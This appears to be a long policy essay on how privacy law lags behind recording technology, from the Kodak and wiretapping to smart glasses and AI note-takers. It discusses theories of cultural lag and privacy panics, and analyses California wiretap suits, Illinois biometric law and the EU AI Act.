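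| Technology and start date | Response | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable camera, from the first Kodak (1888) | Complaints in newspapers | 1888 | under 1 year |
| | Kodak ban at Asbury Park | 1891 | 3 years |
| | New York's statute | 1903 | 15 years |
| | Privacy tort in Georgia | 1905 | 17 years |
| | German law on pictures of people | 1907 | 19 years |
| | Privacy tort in Minnesota | 1998 | 110 years |
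| Telegraph tapping, from the first line to the West Coast (1861) | California's ban | 1862 | 1 year |
| Police telephone tapping, from its start in New York (1895) | New York hearings | 1916 | 21 years |
| | *Olmstead* ruling | 1928 | 33 years |
| | Section 605 | 1934 | 39 years |
| | *Katz* ruling | 1967 | 72 years |
| | Title III | 1968 | 73 years |
| Telephone recorders, from the Army's first use (1938) | FCC's beep rule | 1947 | 9 years |
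| Google Glass, from its announcement (April 2012) | Ban at a Seattle bar | 2013 | 11 months |
| | Data protection authorities' joint letter | 2013 | 14 months |
| | Statute | none | |
| Facebook and Ray-Ban's glasses, from their launch (September 2021) | Irish regulator's statement | 2021 | under 1 year |
| | Ban in Philadelphia's courts | 2026 | 4½ years |
| | European regulators' joint statement | 2026 | 5 years |

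The Supreme Court took 39 years, from *Olmstead* (1928) to *Katz* (1967), to reverse its ruling that tapping a telephone was not a search.

### Where to start the clock

How long New York took to pass its statute depends on when the portable camera arrived, and there are several reasonable dates for that. PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021) puts the price of the 1888 Kodak at over $700 in today's money. It argues that reporters bought many of the early cameras, so the first people to complain were rich people who made headlines. The bathers at Asbury Park fit that account poorly, but at that price few Americans probably encountered a Kodak in its first years. Counting from the $1 Brownie of 1900 instead of the 1888 Kodak cuts New York's lag from fifteen years to three.

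It is also hard to choose a date from which to measure adjustment to the telephone. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, notes that only about a third of American homes had a telephone in 1920, and that most of those shared a line with other families. Another possible starting point is the New York affair of 1916, which The New Republic calls the first national scandal over wiretapping.

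| Response | Earliest device | First sale or police use | Mass use | First scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's statute (1903) | about 20 years (small cameras, early 1880s) | 15 years (Kodak, 1888) | 3 years (Brownie, 1900) | 1 year (Roberson's defeat, 1902) |
| Title III (1968) | 92 years (telephone, 1876) | 73 years (New York police, 1895) | 48 years (a third of homes, 1920) | 52 years (New York hearings, 1916) |
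| European regulators' statement (2026) | 14 years (Glass, 2012) | 5 years (Facebook and Ray-Ban, 2021) | 1 year (7 million pairs sold, 2025) | under 1 year (press reports, 2026) |

New York's legislators look slow if we measure from the arrival of the camera, but prompt if we measure from Abigail Roberson's case. Congress looks slow from any of these starting dates, since even the shortest gap is 48 years. The Seattle bar banned Google Glass 11 months after Google announced it but 14 months before the American public could buy it, so whether there was any lag depends on the starting date.

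### What the lags have in common

A new start date changes every lag for that technology by the same number of years, so it cannot change the order of the responses or the time between them. New York's statute followed the Asbury Park ban by 12 years whichever start date is used. The clearest pattern is also in the order. People who could act alone, such as a newspaper editor, the founder of a resort or the owner of a bar, usually acted within about three years, while responses that needed a majority of judges or legislators usually took much longer.

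The evidence that venue rules come before statutes is thin, because only one of the three technologies, the portable camera, went through both stages, with the beach ban of 1891 and the act of 1903. Wiretapping never had venue rules, because a telephone line has no entrance where an owner could enforce them. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers before any state had passed a law about it. California's legislators, who banned telegraph tapping within a year, and the Irish regulator, who questioned Facebook's glasses within weeks, are both exceptions to the wider pattern.

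The comparison between New York and Congress is also unfair, because New York was one of the fastest of about 45 states, while there is only one Congress. Among dozens of legislatures, at least one will nearly always act early. A list of completed lags also makes adjustment look quicker than it was, because it leaves out the slowest cases, the responses that never came. The histories are not independent of each other either. Louis Brandeis co-wrote the 1890 article and also wrote the *Olmstead* dissent, whose position the Court largely adopted in 1967.

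### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

In the 1920s the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions change the conditions people live in, while laws and customs suited to the old conditions persist for a time. He called this delay *cultural lag*. The idea was popular into the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*.

Ogburn worked through one example in detail, compensation for injured workers. When people used hand tools and accidents were few, it made sense for an injured worker to sue whoever had been careless. Factories and railways multiplied the accidents, and judges allowed employers defences that made these lawsuits very hard to win. Most American states did not replace the lawsuits with nearly automatic payments until around 1915. Ogburn thought the change had been needed since some time between 1850 and 1870, a lag of about half a century.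 To show that it was already needed by 1870, he applied an accident rate from 1913 to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870, and estimated 3,500 deaths a year.

Ogburn could look up the end date, but he set the start date by his own judgement of how many deaths were enough. Critics have long called cultural lag subjective for reasons like this. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that the idea stayed popular because it let scholars criticise society while appearing only to measure it. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne adds that Ogburn assumed change is progress, and finds selective bias in his hypothesis.

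Ogburn claimed only that the new rule fitted the new conditions better than the old one, and he accepted that no fit is perfect. This standard works for the camera, since New York's statute protected studio sitters better than contract law had. It works badly for wiretapping, because people disagreed about what a better fit would be. Senator Long wanted hardly any tapping and Senator McClellan wanted more, so whether Title III ended a lag depends on which of them was right.

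Ogburn thought rules normally come after the technology. He allowed that people might sometimes prepare a rule beforehand, but thought this would take a great deal of planning and prediction. Dave Meinert, however, set a rule in advance for his Seattle bar through a partly joking Facebook post.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a reason why such delays are hard to shorten. While a technology is new, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little at first because a young technology is still changing and its effects show only once people have built it into their lives.

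Two cases support Collingridge's view that rules are easier to make early. Kodak owners were easy to ban from a beach while there were few of them, and police resisted limits on wiretapping once they relied on it. Collingridge also expected early rules to be less well informed than late ones, but ignorance was seldom the main obstacle. Some people knew early what was likely to go wrong but had no power to prevent it. Newspapers described the harm of the secret snapshot in the Kodak's first year. In 2013, customers in Seattle's cafés worried that smart glasses would let abusive men identify former partners, 11 years before two Harvard students showed how to do it.

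Technologies have not always been hard to control after they were widely adopted. Meta had already sold millions of glasses when it updated their software to stop the camera if someone tampered with the light that signals recording. In 1947, by contrast, the FCC could not alter recorders that customers had already bought. A defender of Collingridge, who argued that late control is difficult, could reply that the update shows Meta has a lot of control over the glasses and others have very little.

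Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He did not conclude that people should ban things early. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more than they use his remedies. Norway's plan for a temporary ban on smart glasses is close to Collingridge's advice, provided the government can still lift it.

### The privacy panic cycle

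Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, worry more about early alarm than slow rules. In their account, summarised in ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new device, and the news media pass these on to policymakers and the public. The fear subsides as people get to know the product, but memories fade and the next device sets off the same sequence. Castro's *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015) calls the four stages "trusting beginnings", "rising panic", "deflating fears" and "moving on". ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) gives examples from the Kodak of 1888 to commercial drones.

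Castro and McQuinn argue that fear can put consumers off a useful product and can push officials into bad rules or needless delay, as they think happened with smart electricity meters and electronic identity documents in the United States. Their evidence on Glass is a poll in which seven out of ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns. The poll is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those people would not have paid $1,500 for Glass anyway. In his own slides, Castro put the heading "Poll Numbers Should Not Drive Policymaking" above a survey in which 87% of consumers worried about the data that smart devices collect.

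ITIF's *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, October 2026) describes the bans in British pubs and the criminal complaint in Germany as the reaction that the cycle predicts. Ambrose points out that phones can also livestream all day, without a warning light, and that the glasses help blind people. She thinks policymakers should use existing laws, and should also ban accessories that defeat the recording light, just as American law bans radar jammers and many states ban covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. The accessory ban is sensible, but it would be a new rule made for smart glasses.

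Stewart Baker, a lawyer who once worked for the National Security Agency, puts the same view more bluntly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said moral panics "have become a business model" for some privacy groups. He advised companies facing a moral panic to treat their critics with respect and remember that time was on their side.

The snapshot is the strongest historical evidence for Castro and McQuinn's view. People stopped fearing the Kodak once most families had a camera, and the early worries about snapshots at picnics now seem unfounded. But Castro and McQuinn also argue that dire warnings "routinely fail to materialize", and several of the warnings came true. Warren and Brandeis wrote in 1890 that the law did not protect people's portraits, and within a few years advertisers were printing portraits without permission. President Roosevelt predicted in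 1940 that wiretapping would lead to abuse, and the government later wiretapped Martin Luther King.

ITIF could answer that such harms were rare compared with the number of harmless snapshots and calls, and that the law dealt with them. But the law could do so partly because of earlier alarm. Ambrose relies partly on the statutes about recording conversations that exist in all 50 states, many of them from the 1960s, and legislators wrote such laws because people were alarmed about hidden microphones. New York would have had no statute to apply to later cases if its legislators had waited in 1903 for the outcry over Roberson to die down. Alarm also produced poor rules, such as the FCC's beep, so legislators can infer little from public fear about whether the rule it inspires will be good.

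Wittes and Liu (2016), in *Privacy paradox*, make a related argument that does not depend on panic: people worry about the privacy a technology takes from them and hardly notice the privacy it gives them. For example, people can type an embarrassing question into a search engine instead of asking another person. This is a fair point, and a blind person whose glasses read out a letter no longer has to show it to a neighbour. But a search engine's user both gains and loses privacy, whereas with a camera the wearer gains and the bystander loses, so the wearer's benefits do not settle what anybody owes the bystander.

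### Courts that restore the balance

Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in police searches, argues that judges do keep up, though often slowly. According to his theory of *equilibrium adjustment*, the Supreme Court restores the earlier balance by tightening Fourth Amendment rules on searches when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosening them when a new tool helps criminals hide. The theory starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools.

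Telephones helped both criminals and the police, and Kerr thinks that two rulings together restored the old balance between them. Conspirators once had to travel through public streets to meet in a private room. The police could watch them on the way but needed a warrant to enter the room. Since *Katz*, the police have needed a warrant to listen to a call, just as they did to enter the room. In *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979, the Court ruled that the police need no warrant to record the numbers a suspect dials, which Kerr compares to watching him in the street.

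Kerr attributes the 39 years between *Olmstead* and *Katz* to the Court ruling too early. *Olmstead* was the first reported criminal case in which federal agents had used a telephone tap, and in 1928 the justices could not know that the telephone would replace private meetings. He concludes that courts should generally wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because Congress is more likely to act if judges have not, and because a mistaken early precedent can delay the right answer for decades. A 2011 ruling may have made mistakes harder to correct, because prosecutors can now usually still use the evidence against a defendant who persuades the Court to overturn a precedent.

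Many justices share his caution. In a 2010 case about a police officer's text messages, the majority declined to decide how far the Fourth Amendment protects messages in general, because the role of the technology was not yet clear. Justice Antonin Scalia called this approach "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* objects more practically that social norms do not settle by themselves while judges wait, and that a court that stays out gives up its influence on how they form.

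The history of wiretapping fits Kerr's claim about Congress poorly. Congress passed section 605 six years after the Court's wiretapping ruling in *Olmstead*. For the next three decades it failed to agree on a comprehensive law, while the Court left its rule on telephone taps unchanged. Congress then passed Title III six months after *Katz*, so that ruling seems to have prompted legislation rather than prevented it. Kerr could reasonably reply that the telephone was no longer new by 1967, so *Katz* was not the kind of early ruling he warns against.

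In *An Original Take on Originalism*, Christopher Slobogin (2011), another scholar of criminal procedure, doubts the theory itself. He objects that the baseline depends on the judge. In a 2001 case about police who pointed a heat sensor at a house, he says, one justice compared the sensor with colonial police work and another compared it with modern investigative tools. He also thinks dialled numbers are not comparable to watching the street, because no eighteenth-century officer could have followed everybody a suspect contacted for months. Finally, he argues that a theory always based on the past cannot account for changes in people's views of privacy.

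He also complained that the theory would fit either outcome in a pending case, *United States v. Jones*, in which police had tracked a car by satellite for 28 days. Weeks later all nine justices found that there had been a search, but the majority sought to restore the privacy of 1791 and others that of the years before computers. Kerr's reply, *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, treats the decision as support for his theory, because justices of different schools had all used his method. He accepts that the method frames hard cases without deciding them. Later rulings on searches of mobile phones and their location records took the same approach, and Kerr now calls equilibrium adjustment the Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*.

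A theory that fits whichever side wins is hard to test, and its fit with the past is little help in predicting how quickly the next adjustment will come. This theory also covers only the government, not private individuals such as a man who films women through his sunglasses. Still, Warren and Brandeis reasoned in a similar way when they argued that tort law should replace the protection that contract law had given people who sat for studio portraits.

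### Getting used to being watched

*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) rejects Kerr's account and argues that under present law "equilibrium adjustment is impossible". Since *Katz*, American courts have asked whether a person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. People who live among cameras come to expect them, so the test protects less as surveillance spreads.

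Hartzog and colleagues call large invasions of privacy "chops" and small ones "nicks". Judges and legislators respond to chops, such as the release of someone's intimate photographs, but ignore nicks, such as one more doorbell camera, because they do no obvious harm to anyone in particular. Each nick makes the next one seem ordinary, and no rule sets a limit.

Some psychological research supports the idea that people come to accept surveillance as they get used to it. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the psychologist Adam Bear suggest that when something becomes more frequent, people see it as more normal, not just more common. Hartzog and colleagues distinguish two effects surveillance might have, which are that people stop noticing it or that they come to approve of it. They acknowledge uncertainty about whether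 the second effect exists and how widespread it is, and say that people who seem indifferent may only have accepted that they can do nothing.

Some of the café customers in 2013 reasoned as this account suggests, attributing their indifference to street cameras and phones. The evidence on wiretapping fits the account less well, since most Americans still disapproved of it in the 1990s. *Privacy Nicks* also gives cameras on glasses as an example of a nick, yet they provoked more bans in 2026 than Glass had in 2013, after another 13 years of widespread phone use. Hartzog and colleagues could say that the scandals had turned a nick into a chop. That may be right, but if only the public reaction shows whether something is a nick or a chop, the distinction cannot predict that reaction.

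They favour rules about how companies design their products and outright bans on some tools, remedies that do not depend on what people are used to. On this view, Norway's proposed ban on smart glasses in parks and museums is a reasonable way to stop people from getting used to them, whereas ITIF would see the ban as a panic. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023) adds that growing used to state surveillance harms racial minorities more, because the police already watch them more closely and arrest them at higher rates.

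### Why a fear fades

Ambrose notes that police body cameras met resistance in the 2010s and that public sentiment has since largely shifted. Sentiment can shift this way because the device did little harm, because rules or better design limited the harm, or because people gave up objecting. Castro's slides illustrate the cycle with a count of articles about privacy and RFID, the radio tags that shops attach to goods. But news coverage would fall in all three cases, so a count of articles doesn't show which one happened.

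If the harm was always small, it should be as rare in places without a rule as in places with one. New York and Rhode Island would make a good comparison, because Rhode Island went without a statute for more than half a century longer. A researcher could count the advertisements in both states' newspapers that used private people's portraits without permission. Counting lawsuits would be misleading, because a new right to sue produces lawsuits. A fall only in New York would suggest that the statute had worked, while a fall in both states would favour Samantha Barbas's explanation, the growing supply of willing models.

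If people are resigned to being filmed, more of them should object when objecting becomes easy. Surveys could ask separately whether people mind being filmed and whether they think complaining would do any good. If the phone alerts that European regulators have suggested were free and worked with every make of glasses, people who had given up would have a reason to sign up, unlike those who had never minded. Complaints alone are a poor measure of whether people mind, since few of the bystanders in the Chinese survey of 2026 would have complained to anyone in authority.

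Interviewing the same people over several years would show whether attitudes shift because individuals change their minds or because a generation that never knew the old rules replaces them. Researchers would also have to interview the people the device records most, since a majority can stop worrying about a harm that mostly falls on others.

Without evidence of this kind, a lack of objections is weak evidence that people have adjusted. In 2017, nobody defended what remained of the FCC's beep rule. Callers may no longer have minded being recorded, or consent laws in states like California may have protected them well enough. It is just as likely that hardly anyone remembered the rule existed.

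## How recording and image laws apply to AI that sees and hears

Lawyers kept finding new uses for California's wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act, while the FCC's beep rule fell out of use. Legislators passed the act in 1967, when people worried about tapped telephones and hidden microphones. Since 2023, plaintiffs have used it to sue companies whose AI transcribes phone calls and video meetings.

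Four kinds of AI product now raise questions that cameras and wiretaps raised earlier. AI note-takers transcribe and summarise meetings. Pendants, clips and wristbands do the same for what their wearers say and hear during the day. Live assistants in glasses answer questions about what the camera sees, and screen-reading agents take screenshots so that they can click and type for the user. How the older laws apply depends mostly on whether an outsider listened, anyone made a recording, a business used a person's image, or the user was acting privately.

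### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Lawsuits against AI companies rely mainly on three sections of the California act, which Bleicher and Landis (2026) set out in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. Section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication in transit without authority. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless everyone consents. Section 632.7 prohibits recording calls on mobile and cordless telephones without everyone's consent, even if the call is not confidential. Section 637.2 lets victims sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to the National Law Review.

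A party to a call can tape it without breaking California's section 631, because under that section people can't eavesdrop on their own conversations. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court decided that a party may not secretly let someone else listen on an extension telephone. AI transcription resembles both cases, because one party switches it on, like a tape recorder, but the words go to another company's computers.

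In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to Verizon, Home Depot, Uber and Discover sued over Google software that transcribes a customer service call as it happens and suggests replies to the employee. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ambriz v. Google* order dismissed the first complaint but let the plaintiffs try again. They did better in February 2025. Judges in earlier cases had disagreed about when a software company counts as an outsider, and had developed two tests:

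- Under the *extension test*, the software company is merely a tool of the business that hired it, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes.
- Under the *capability test*, it is an outsider if it is able to use them for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

The judge in *Ambriz* chose the capability test and let the case proceed, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains.

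Suppose two companies sell identical transcription software to call centres, but only one trains its AI on the calls. The extension test treats only that company as an eavesdropper, while the capability test may cover both, because the other company could start training on calls too. The capability test is better for callers, who cannot read the contract between the call centre and its supplier. But it also treats almost any company that stores calls on its own servers as a possible eavesdropper, even if the company has firmly promised not to use them. This gives companies less reason to make that promise.

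Most rulings so far decide only whether a complaint is good enough to proceed.

| Case | What the software or service did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Transcribed customer service calls and suggested replies | Proceeding since February 2025; Google is again asking the court to dismiss it |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Took telephone orders for Domino's | Survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025 |
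| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Analysed calls to companies for phrases and mood | Survived a motion to dismiss in November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribed calls to dental clinics | Dismissed in January, under federal law only |
| *Guerra v. Papa John's* | Handled calls for a pizza chain | Companies won in June |
| *Thele v. Google* | Analysed users' email, chats and meetings | Dismissed in July; plaintiffs have amended |
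| *Brewer v. Otter.ai* and related suits | Joined and transcribed video meetings | Main claims survived in August |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Transcribed meetings from one user's computer | Filed in July |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Answered calls to a Chipotle restaurant | Filed in July |

The *Guerra* case went further than the others, and the court granted summary judgment, deciding for the companies without a trial. The California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) notes that the decision might shape later cases. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for defence lawyers, treats it as a sign that courts are starting to favour defendants. However, a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and seven weeks later Judge Eumi Lee let the Otter plaintiffs proceed.

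### The Otter.ai ruling

Justin Brewer sued Otter, which sells an AI note-taker, in August 2025 because another participant's Otter software had recorded him in a meeting. He had never had an Otter account. In the combined suits, the plaintiffs allege that the software joins video meetings by itself, takes screenshots, makes *voiceprints* (measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker) and sends everything to Otter, which uses it to train AI. Otter's privacy policy asks account holders to get the other participants' consent. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' objection that few participants see the policy.

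Otter answered that it only does what the meeting's host asks. On 13 August 2026 Judge Lee found it plausible that Otter was an outsider, because the complaint alleged that it kept the conversations and used them for its own products. She let the California, federal and Illinois claims proceed, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports, but dismissed the claims under computer-hacking laws. O'Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, adds that the ordinary invasion of privacy claim survived only for a plaintiff who had described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough.

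The ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove their factual claims, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) correctly reports. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) goes too far in presenting it as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper, because at this stage a judge assumes that those claims are true.

The federal claim is the weaker one. Federal law allows recording if one party consents, and the Otter user did. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a tort. It was meant for cases such as recording a call to blackmail the other party, and if the secret recording itself could count as the tort, one party's consent would rarely be enough. Judge Lee thought it plausible that the exception applied. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* doubts that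 the exception will be enough for the similar claim against Granola to succeed. The plaintiff in that case lives in Florida and may have trouble relying on Californian law on behalf of people across the country.

Federal law has another exception, for a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. In *Lisota*, an Illinois federal judge applied it to RingCentral, a telephone service that advertises itself as powered by AI, because transcription was part of the service it sold. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the judge distinguished the case from those in which a company used what it heard for targeted advertising. Oddly, this reasoning makes a company safer under federal law the more openly it sells AI listening as its product, although the caller, who bought nothing, may be no better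 informed.

Some plaintiffs never reach these questions because federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury. Aiello (2025) argued in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that the capability test would fail on this requirement after the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that routine website tracking caused no actual harm. So far, that has not happened in cases where AI listened to speech. The judges in *Lisota* and the Otter suits found an injury adequately alleged, and the *Lisota* judge compared secret listening to the old tort of intrusion. *Thele* fits Aiello's argument better, because the plaintiffs could not name any personal information that Google's AI had read and could have switched the feature off. But someone who writes to a Gmail user cannot change that user's settings, and people outside Google are unlikely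 to know which messages its software read.

### What callers agree to

A recorded announcement used to settle most disputes about business calls. The plaintiff in the SoundHound case heard that her call "will be recorded" but argues that the announcement did not disclose that an outside AI company would keep her words to improve its own products. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy in support. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports her allegation that calls to the restaurant went to SoundHound's servers before anyone greeted her, which would have left her little chance to learn who was listening.

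In *Ambriz*, Google replies that its customers did tell callers about outside providers, in disclosures that Google requires. If the court agrees, these lawsuits may in practice lead to longer announcements, and callers who need to reach their telephone company will still stay on the line.

Granola's software captures a meeting's sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so it does not appear as a participant. The company advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." It offers notices to the other participants, but the user has to turn them on. People who never learn of the software cannot consent to it, and only account holders can opt out of the use of anonymised meeting data for training.

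People have begun to keep AI note-takers out of meetings without waiting for judges to rule on them. By June 2026 corporate lawyers were ejecting them before meetings started, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Like the Seattle bar's ban on Google Glass, this works only against recorders that people can see. A host can eject Otter, which appears in the list of participants, but not Granola, which doesn't appear there.

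If judges settle on the extension test, a company could avoid most of this liability by promising not to use the conversations itself. A note-taker that ran entirely on the user's laptop would involve no outsider. In California, Section 632 would still require everyone's consent if the conversation was confidential, but in most states the user could lawfully transcribe every conversation he took part in. The eavesdropper test therefore covers a company's use, for its own purposes, of what its software picks up, but people in the meeting may object to other things as well.

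### When nothing is kept

Someone can violate a wiretap law without storing a recording. The listeners in Olmstead took notes in the 1920s, and Title III covers using a device to acquire the contents of a call, whether or not the listener keeps them. O'Connell, who advises wealth managers, similarly concludes that using a note-taking tool can bring liability under California's act even if the tool never saves the audio, because the transcription is itself the interception. Deleting the audio and keeping the text therefore does little to help a company in court.

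Pendants are a harder case because they record more than the wearer's own conversations. She is a party to those, so federal law and most states allow her to transcribe them. But a microphone that is on all day also picks up the couple at the next table. Title III protects face-to-face speech only if the speakers are justified in expecting that nobody is intercepting it, and people talking loudly in a café may not be. Google Assistant, an earlier device that listens for a spoken phrase, sometimes started recording by mistake. According to PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for $68 million voice assistant privacy settlement*, Belgian journalists found 153 such conversations among more than a thousand recordings. The lawsuit lasted nearly six years, and in March 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $68 million settlement. The maker of a pendant that is supposed to listen all day, however,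 cannot be accused of breaking a promise to listen only on command.

An AI tool that records a conversation can also create the evidence that people consented to the recording. In two California lawsuits, patients allege that AI tools recorded their medical visits without permission and wrote notes falsely stating that they had agreed. If that is true, these patients have to dispute their own medical records to show they did not consent.

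The law restricts taking pictures much less than recording sound. American wiretap statutes cover words, so they do not apply to a camera without sound. Suppose a man asks his smart glasses whether the woman across the café looks unhappy. The glasses send her picture to a server, the AI answers, and the company deletes the picture. Nobody published it, so New York's statute of 1903 does not apply. She was in a public place, where Prosser thought taking a photograph was not an intrusion. European data protection law does apply to the company, because analysing a picture of an identifiable person counts as processing even if it lasts a second. Germany's criminal law against taking or transmitting pictures of people in homes and other sheltered places would not protect her in a café.

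Screen-reading agents escape the wiretap laws for a different reason. Microsoft's Recall, released in 2025, saves a picture of a consenting user's screen every few seconds so that the user can search for anything that was on it. These pictures can include a friend's private message. It is hard to call this an interception in transit, because the message had already reached the user, who is a party to the conversation. Recall also keeps its pictures on the user's own computer, so no outsider receives the message. The friend still loses control over how long her message lasts if she chose an app that deletes messages after a day.

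### Training as a use of someone's image

Judge Gray, dissenting in Roberson's case, wanted the law to stop people from using another person's picture for gain. Companies that train AI on footage from smart glasses gain from the strangers in it. In the American lawsuit over videos that Meta's contractors reviewed, dozens of consumers have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to appear in the footage, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* reports that lawyers doubt whether privacy laws and product disclosures adequately address the risk to people who do not use the glasses.

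The older tort is a poor fit for the use of faces in training data. Advertisers in 1900 chose particular portraits, and Abigail Roberson's face sold flour because shoppers saw it. Nobody sees a passer-by's face in training data, and AI companies need images of many people, not hers in particular. If damages depend on the value of using her picture, as the Georgia Supreme Court suggested in 2013, the passer-by might recover a few cents.

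Commercial gain has instead become relevant again in the wiretap cases, where courts applying the extension test consider whether the software company used a conversation for its own purposes. A stranger recorded by smart glasses while talking may therefore have a better claim than one recorded while walking past in silence.

### Naming a stranger on sight

The Harvard students who identified strangers through Meta's glasses in 2024 combined products available to anyone. A face search site found other pictures of a stranger's face online, and an AI model worked out the person's name from the pages where those pictures appeared. Searching for the name could then produce a home address. The students built the program to warn people and did not release it.

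Facebook stopped recognising people in users' photographs in 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion face templates, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit. Its parent company, Meta, later worked on a face recognition feature for its glasses, called Name Tag, and removed it in 2026. The removal was a company decision, like Google's refusal to approve face recognition apps for Glass, and Meta could reverse it.

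The Illinois lawsuit relied on the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of somebody's face, a private company or individual must tell the person in writing, say why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data. Victims can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, though since 2024 a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data in the same way owes damages only once. The law can cover a scan of a face in an ordinary photograph, though not the photograph itself. Because the duty applies when the scan is collected, deleting it immediately is no defence.

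A Chicagoan who used the students' program on a crowded train would need a signed release from each passenger before scanning them. The act therefore effectively bans identifying strangers with glasses, although legislators had fingerprint payments in mind when they passed it. Because of the act, Google does not offer familiar-face recognition on its Nest home cameras in Illinois.

Two lawsuits over Meta's Messenger service show how much the statute matters. An Illinois woman accused Meta of collecting her voiceprint, and in June 2026 a federal judge let her case continue because the parties still disputed whether her recordings could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). A Californian made a similar claim under an anti-hacking law because his state has no equivalent of the Illinois act, and a judge dismissed it in September (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats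 Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026). Illinois users have also sued Zoom over its AI meeting assistant (Richards, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, 2026). Texas has a biometric law too, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion under that law in 2024.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted its *AI Act*, a law regulating AI systems according to their risk, in 2024. Its outright bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking them since that August. Four of them concern perception:

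- Nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by their faces or other physical features in order to deduce such things as race, religion or sexual orientation.
- Police may not identify people by their faces in public spaces in real time, apart from listed exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

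TechnoLlama, a law blog, remarks that the first of these bans reads almost as if its drafters had the Harvard experiment in mind. But that ban is aimed at whoever builds the database, and the students only queried one that somebody else had built. The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to a man wearing smart glasses in a bar. The act's duties for users also exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, much like the household exemption in data protection law.

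A company that sold face recognition for glasses in Europe would face more obstacles. Its product would probably count as remote biometric identification, which the act classes as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. In most cases, data protection law already requires a company to get people's explicit consent before identifying them by their faces. The EDPB wrote in October that combining the glasses with face or voice recognition "raises unprecedented questions regarding societal choices" and poses a high risk in public spaces.

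Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after authorities in Italy, Greece and France had already fined it. Clearview responded that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it.

### What older devices already did

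Each of the new abilities has a partial precedent.

| Ability | An older device that did part of it | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strangers | Cameras that scanned the crowd for wanted people at the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa | Any wearer can do it, using pictures that people posted themselves |
| Inferring things without keeping footage | The heat sensor that police pointed at a house | It can report on mood, health or a document on the table |
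| Continuous sensing | Security cameras and smart speakers | It moves with the wearer into other people's homes |
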